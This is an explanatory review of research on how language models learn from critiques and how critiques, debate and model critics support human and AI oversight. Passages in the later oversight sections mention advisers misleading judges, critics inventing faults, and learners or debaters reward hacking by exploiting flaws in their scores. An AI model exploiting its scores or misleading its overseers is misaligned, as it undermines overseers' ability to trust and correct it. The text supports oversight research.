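Self-distillation subtracts the average reward for first answers from the reward for each second answer. If 20% of first answers are right and every second answer is right, each second answer gets a credit of 0.8. The usual method subtracts the average for second answers instead, so each would get a credit of 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. Even if only 95% of second answers are right, about two thirds of groups of eight will have only right answers, and every answer in those groups will also get a credit of 0.

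The theory behind self-distillation requires every answer the model could give before the critique to remain possible after it. It also weights each second answer by its probability before the critique divided by its probability afterwards. If a critique raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.001 to 0.5, the weight is 0.002, so training would barely count an answer that the critique made much more likely. The researchers got better results without the weights, although dropping them biases the estimate. Both of their methods beat ordinary GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

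Models can also learn the general skill of using feedback. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) had a student model solve mathematics problems in conversation with a teacher model that knew the answer. The student earned a reward only if it solved the problem within four turns. The most direct evidence is the student's error in predicting the correct answer after each of the teacher's comments. Before training, this error showed no clear trend over the conversation. After training on successful ten-turn conversations, it fell steadily. The drop measures how much information the student could use, so the comments had become more informative to it.

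The skill carried over from mathematics to programming and from programming to mathematics. It also helped on a test that reveals a problem in pieces over several turns. The table shows Gemma-3-12B's percentage accuracy on that test's mathematics problems after different kinds of training on other mathematics problems.

| Training | Whole problem at once | Problem in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 |
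| Single answers, reinforcement learning | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Conversations, imitation | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| Conversations, reinforcement learning | 94.1 | 69.9 |

Training on single answers made the model slightly better at mathematics but hardly better at using information that arrived later. Training on conversations added about 7 points. A large gap still remained, since the trained model solved 94.1% of the problems when it saw them in full.

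A stronger teacher helped much more when the student was using feedback than when the student was learning to use it. A student that practised with a teacher of its own level did about as well as one that practised with a stronger teacher. But untrained students solved more problems with stronger teachers, so the quality of the feedback matters too.

### Leaked answers and ignored examples

A teacher that knows the answer may give it away, and the student then appears to have learned from the explanation. In *LANPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced this effect on purpose by giving a model the correct answer to the mathematics problem it was working on during reinforcement learning. Training accuracy rose quickly, but accuracy on new problems was no better than with GRPO.

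Leakage makes text look more informative than it is, because a message can carry a lot of information about the current problem without helping with the next one. Suppose a learner trains on 1,000 versions of the 64-solution task, each with its own hidden solution. If the critic always states the solution, every message carries 6 bits and every revision is correct. But none of those 6,000 bits help with a new version, where the learner's first guess is still right only one time in 64. A comment that explained a method common to all versions might carry fewer bits about the current solution but be much more useful on later versions.

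Masking the final answer only partly prevents a critique from leaking the solution, because the critique can still give every step except the last. Such leaks would have raised the solvers' accuracy in *Feedback Friction*, so they can't explain the shortfall. They are a bigger concern when a study reports a large gain from critiques. Accuracy rose in Cook and colleagues' mathematics conversations, but this may be partly because the student learned to draw hints out of its teacher. Their other experiments are less vulnerable to leaks, because the teacher supplied pieces of the problem or worked from the results of public software tests.

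Li and colleagues avoided leaks by giving the model correct solutions to other problems, but the model then often ignored these examples and answered directly, an opposite failure they call behaviour collapse. Training does little to teach a model to use examples if it can earn the reward without them. Accuracy was again no better than with GRPO, although similar examples had helped an already trained model when the researchers simply added them to its prompt.

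LANPO has the model criticize its own earlier attempts without knowing whether they were right. It also turns solutions to similar problems into general advice and tells the model to assess that advice before answering. On new problems, with no feedback at test time, models trained in these ways scored 0.6 to 2.6 points higher on average than models trained with GRPO. Self-criticism alone added about 1.5 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger. It brought in no outside information, so the gain must have come from the extra thinking the model did in training.

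### Text, model or training method

*Feedback Friction* is strong evidence that the critique's text isn't the only limit, because solvers failed even when the critic knew the answer and explained it well. The remaining limit is unlikely to be fixed in the model, since Cook and colleagues found that the same model used feedback better after a different kind of training. Training probably accounts for a substantial part of the shortfall in models of that size. The evidence for this is weaker in very small models, where İşcan's attempt to train on errors had no measurable effect. In the translation study, poor critiques are as plausible an explanation as poor reading.

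No single experiment here separates the three causes, but one could. Researchers would collect wrong answers, write a critique of each with the solution masked, and have the learner revise under four conditions:

1. with the critique of its own answer;
2. with a critique of another wrong answer, of the same length and format;
3. with the bare verdict;
4. with no feedback, only another attempt.

*MetaShare* (2026) shows how closely the first two conditions can match. Its control shuffles an agent's records of past failures but keeps their position, heading, length and layout, so only the link between each description and its outcome is lost. Swapping the critique tests whether the learner reads the content. The bare verdict is the better baseline for measuring how much the content helps, because a swapped critique can mislead the learner and make the true one look more useful than it is.

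The researchers would run all four conditions on a much stronger model and on three versions of the learner: one with no further training, one trained on single answers and one trained on conversations with feedback. If even the stronger model gains no more from the critiques than from the verdicts, the limit is probably in the text. If the stronger model gains more from the critiques but no version of the learner does, the limit is in the learner. If the only version of the learner that gains more is the one trained on conversations, the problem was the earlier training.

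The stronger model must not be able to solve the problems alone, or we could learn nothing about the critiques from its success. Tasks with a hidden solution guarantee this, because the model cannot deduce that the answer is B-D-A.

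## What oversight gains from critiques

If a learner gets more from critiques than from scores, it makes fewer mistakes before it improves, so its overseer has fewer to tolerate. In some settings, a limit on the total number of mistakes is a safety assurance. Critiques can also directly help the overseer notice faults it would otherwise miss. Most experiments on oversight concern this use.

### When average regret is enough

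A setting is low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. The overseer then cares only about average behaviour over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain the system. A model that answers routine customer questions may be in such a setting, because a bad reply does little harm and the developers can soon train on it. A model that can delete a company's backups is not in a low-stakes setting, because one deletion could do serious harm.

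Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can change the expected outcome if the system behaves well from then on. Let $k$ be the delay, in decisions, before the developers can train on the result. The goal in a low-stakes setting is to lose no more than the order of

$$\rho \, k \sqrt{T}$$

over $T$ decisions, compared with a system that does what its developers want. With $\rho = 1$, $k = 10$ and a million decisions, that is 10,000 in total, or 0.01 per decision. With 100 million decisions it falls to 0.001 per decision.

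Such a bound means that nobody has to foresee every unusual input. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while and then adapts, and we assume the overseer can tolerate the losses in the meantime. But for gradient descent, the usual training method, the bound holds only if the loss function is convex, which it isn't for neural networks. The bound also requires a good enough score for every decision. If the overseer can't recognize bad decisions, harm can build up through thousands of small steps that no person understands, while the measured regret stays low.

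### Counting outputs

With bandit feedback on $K$ unrelated actions, the best regret any learner can guarantee over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. Since a learner can't lose more than 1 per round, this bound is informative only once $T$ exceeds $K$. A language model that writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has $50{,}000^{100}$ possible outputs, or about $10^{470}$. No system will ever run for that many rounds, so the bound is never informative in this setting.

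Detailed feedback seems to solve the problem. If exactly one of these outputs were correct, Xu and colleagues' formulas for the hidden-solution task would give the following values.

| Feedback | Order of the dimension |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong | $10^{470}$ |
| Position of the first wrong token | 5,000,000 |
| Correction of the first wrong token | 100 |
| The full text | 1 |

Language models can learn from scores despite the vast number of possible outputs, because almost all of these outputs are gibberish that a pretrained model would hardly ever write, and most questions have many acceptable answers. The chance $p$ that the model's next attempt is acceptable is a better guide to a task's difficulty than the number of outputs. Finding an acceptable answer takes about $1/p$ attempts on average, so if $p$ is 1%, it takes about 100 attempts, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

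Learning from scores alone is impractical when $p$ is tiny. If $p$ is one in a billion, the learner would need about a billion attempts to earn its first reward. A critique could shorten the search enormously, but not if it is reward-equivalent. An overseer who relies on critiques to make such a task learnable therefore has to show that they contain more information than whether the attempt succeeded.

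### Teaching the learner and informing the overseer

A learner can read a critique and try again, or an overseer can read it and then give the learner a score. Tayal and colleagues draw a related distinction between feedback that redirects a single answer and feedback that developers compress into a training signal, which affects every later answer.

Critiques can help an overseer even if the learner receives only a score. Suppose half of all answers are right and an unaided overseer judges 60% of them correctly. Each score then gives the learner about 0.03 bits of information about whether the answer is right. If critiques raise the overseer's accuracy to 90%, each score gives about 0.53 bits, roughly 18 times as much.

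For the learner, we asked whether the text adds anything to the true reward, but the overseer doesn't know the true reward and is trying to estimate it. If the overseer could trust the critic, a reward-equivalent critique would give it everything it needs. The rest of the text matters because it can give the overseer a reason to accept or reject the verdict. For example, the overseer has to take "this program is wrong" on trust, whereas it can test "this program crashes on an empty list" in seconds.

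The difference is large when critics raise false alarms. Suppose 10% of programs have a serious bug, and the critic reports a bug in 90% of those programs and in 30% of the sound ones. Only a quarter of its reports are true. An overseer who saw only the verdicts would reject three sound programs for every faulty one, but could dismiss the false reports if each came with an input claimed to make the program fail.

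### Critics that assist human reviewers

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries of long texts. A model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest, some honestly and some with a deliberately hidden flaw. Reviewers looked for flaws in all three kinds. Half of the reviewers also saw up to eight critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

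Reviewers found the hidden flaws 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. They don't seem to have accepted the critiques without checking them. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers. The average number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The critiques also lowered the average rating of the model's summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

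The assisted reviewers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The study also had no group of reviewers who were told only that a flaw existed, so some of the gain may have come from searching harder.

The same critiques helped the model much less than they helped its overseers. When the model revised its own summaries, revising with a critique beat revising without one only if the researchers generated several critiques and picked the most promising. With the same amount of computing power, generating several revisions without any critique appeared to work better.

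Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can state all the flaws it detects. They had the model write two answers to a question, then chose between them using either the model's own numerical estimate of how likely each answer was to be flawed or written critiques, with a person judging how serious each criticism was. Using the estimates led to better choices on summaries and a logic task called 3-SAT, while using the critiques led to better choices on addition and reading comprehension. The gap on summaries didn't shrink in larger models.

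On those two tasks, the model's numerical estimate contained information that its critiques left out. Some of this information may not concern flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognize a careless writer by style and lower its estimate without finding a mistake. An overseer who reads only the critiques misses this information, and should probably ask for the estimate as well.

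In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so that the researchers had known errors to test for. They then trained a critic called CriticGPT on people's ratings of critiques. Human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they caught fewer of the inserted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT and far fewer than CriticGPT. For bugs that a model had made by itself, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

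The critics also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete them were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues could also adjust the tradeoff between real and invented bugs by generating many critiques and choosing among them with a bonus for each additional comment. They didn't know which tradeoff would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each setting.

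The inserted bugs were essential for training the critic. Versions trained only on critiques of unmodified programs did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check the critiques against. This supports the view that a critique is useful only to the extent that a reader can check it.

In a further test, the critic examined ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer read the critique and found a substantial fault in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic flagged. A confident critique may also have persuaded some reviewers of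 a fault that wasn't there.

McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether better reviews lead to better models. They warn that critics may remove some human biases from the scores but add consistent biases of their own, which a learner can't average out.

### One adviser or two opponents

These critics made mistakes, but nobody had told them to mislead. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. Researchers usually assigned the sides, so the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and a judge who always deferred would do no better than chance.

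*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two influential studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate because half of the advice was wrong. Kenton and colleagues replaced human judges with weak language models and compared debate, consultancy and direct answers on many tasks. When they let the adviser choose which answer to defend, debate had no consistent advantage overall, though it helped if the adviser chose the wrong answer.

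Some of debate's early success came from hiding evidence from the judge. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could quote from a story that the judge had not read. Every accurate quotation gave the judge new information, so the results are weak evidence on whether arguments help a judge who already has all the evidence. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the same criticism of most positive findings on debate, and points out that a liar can win by being more convincing. Hidden evidence also gives a dishonest adviser an advantage. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors by human judges in a 2023 study arose because the single adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

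Recchia and colleagues studied the more realistic case of an adviser that is usually right. In their first experiment, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, before and after talking to a language model. The model's initial answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the model's initial answers would have given them 75%.

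Half of the participants also read arguments by the model for both possible answers. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to rule out chance. When the model's initial answer was wrong, those who read the arguments did clearly better than those who didn't. But in 20 of the 72 cases where people overcame a wrong initial answer, the model had argued for the right one during the conversation, so people may not have caught the error themselves.

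The second experiment gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read the model's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of research questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer. When the answer was wrong, experts thought at least one item on the list would probably lead a non-expert in the right direction. The list still didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it, again no better than copying the model's answers. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

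*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for true or false claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The 507 human judges were not experts in these fields, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic. The model judges in the table started without an assigned belief. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after the arguments.

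| Judge | Arguments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Groups of people, weighted votes | Debate | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |

People who read a debate improved, while those with a single adviser did not. But the debate group started ten points lower than the single-adviser group and finished only nine points higher. The five human experiments averaged about 100 participants each, so a nine-point gap between groups could easily be due to chance. Among models, the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 may also be due to chance, and debate brought no comparable gain in most other settings.

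Judges on a panel can lead each other to the wrong answer. When panels of similar models discussed a debate, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. The opposite happened on diverse panels. This is a reason not to treat several copies of one model as independent overseers.

Each single adviser argued for an assigned claim, so half of them argued for something false. The study is therefore informative about misleading advice, but it doesn't directly test false critiques, because defending a false claim is different from inventing a fault in a good answer.

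### When a model judge checks its critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. In their experiments, a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right, with only the correct answer hidden from it. The comparison condition had no critic. The problems were 976 of the programming tasks in CodeContests+ and the 120 visual logic puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's evaluation set.

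The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often, in a sample of correct judgments, the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarizing the arguments.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain in F1 (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
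| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. The two conditions held or failed together in every pair, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The successful pairs were also the most capable. The first gain depended partly on the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

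Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong solution is the more important error in training because it teaches the learner to repeat it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference, and the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases.

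In the successful pairs, the judge's F1 score ended within 3 points of the critic's. An overseer could therefore have got nearly the same accuracy by ignoring the explanation and using the critic's "agree" or "disagree" as the score. The main comparisons don't include a judge that sees only this verdict, so we can't tell whether the judges needed the explanation. But these critics had no incentive to lie. If a critic did lie, a judge that checked the explanation would have at least some protection, unlike one that copied the verdict.

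All of these results concern the accuracy of scores. They don't show what happens when a model is trained on those scores, which McAleese and colleagues could not test, but there is now some evidence on this. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, compared with standard training on scores from an AI judge. Reward hacking means that the learner exploits flaws in its scores instead of doing the task well. They also describe another 2026 study in which training with a weak judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. More accurate scores therefore don't guarantee that a learner won't learn to exploit them.

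### Rely on critiques, score with them or audit them

People who think that a learner gains more from critiques than from rewards would give it the full text. This makes most sense when the learner rarely succeeds unaided and something other than the critic, such as a set of software tests, scores the revised answer. A bad critique then wastes an attempt but earns no reward, and in a low-stakes setting the overseer can tolerate some of these failures. Without independent scores, a biased critic can lead the learner to a particular wrong answer and keep it there.

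People who think a critique's only useful content is a reward would convert critiques into scores and discard the text. A right-or-wrong score limits how precisely a bad critic can direct the learner, although it doesn't remove consistent bias. Scores are also easy to compare with known results. But learning is slow on hard problems, where nearly every score is 0. Results from Elasky and colleagues suggest that an overseer scoring code and logic tasks might lose little accuracy by using only a good critic's verdict.

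On the third view, the overseer should count only the claims it has checked. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes such a procedure, in which a person accepts a conclusion only if it passes a series of checks. Its guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. If these rates are at most 20% and 5%, a false claim passes one check at most 25% of the time and five independent checks at most about 0.1% of the time.

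But checks are often far from independent, and people may carry them out badly. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers spent 20 minutes on each question and became more confident in wrong answers. Auditing also can't help when an argument contains an error that nobody can locate. It works best when a claim has a quick, decisive test.

For tasks like code, the most defensible policy combines parts of all three. The overseer audits the critic on answers whose quality the overseer knows, uses the critic's verdict as a score if the critic proves accurate, and gives the text of the critique to the learner where independent tests score the revision. For open-ended work such as research plans, there is much less evidence for any policy. Elasky and colleagues expect their explanation to extend to such work but haven't tested it.

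### Measuring a critic before relying on it

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge will verify what the critic says. With a set of answers of known quality, similar to those it will have to judge, an overseer can measure both of these and more:

1. **Its own accuracy without a critic, and the critic's accuracy.** If the critic is no better, its opinion is unlikely to help.
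2. **Its accuracy with the bare verdict and with the full critique.** The difference shows what the explanation adds. The overseer should also compare both figures with the accuracy of simply copying the critic, which the participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments failed to beat.
3. **How many bad answers it approves and how many good ones it rejects.** Planted faults measure the first error, but the overseer also needs good answers to find out how often the critic invents faults.
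4. **Its response to false critiques.** The overseer can have a critic attack good answers and defend bad ones, then count how often it abandons a correct judgment.

The overseer should keep complete records of these tests. In an experiment from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), pairs of model judges exchanged rebuttals, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points when a small model had a much stronger partner. But the program saved only the verdicts. When it couldn't parse a model's first response, it recorded the answer "A", and when it couldn't parse a later one, it kept the previous verdict. Without the original responses, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the discussion.

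The number of test answers matters too. With 400 answers, the overseer can reliably tell a critic that is 80% accurate from a judge that is 70% accurate, since chance would typically shift the difference by about 3 points. Rare errors are harder to measure. If a critic makes no mistakes on 300 answers, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Over a million decisions, that would be 10,000 mistakes, which an overseer could probably accept in replies to customers but not in a system that can delete backups.
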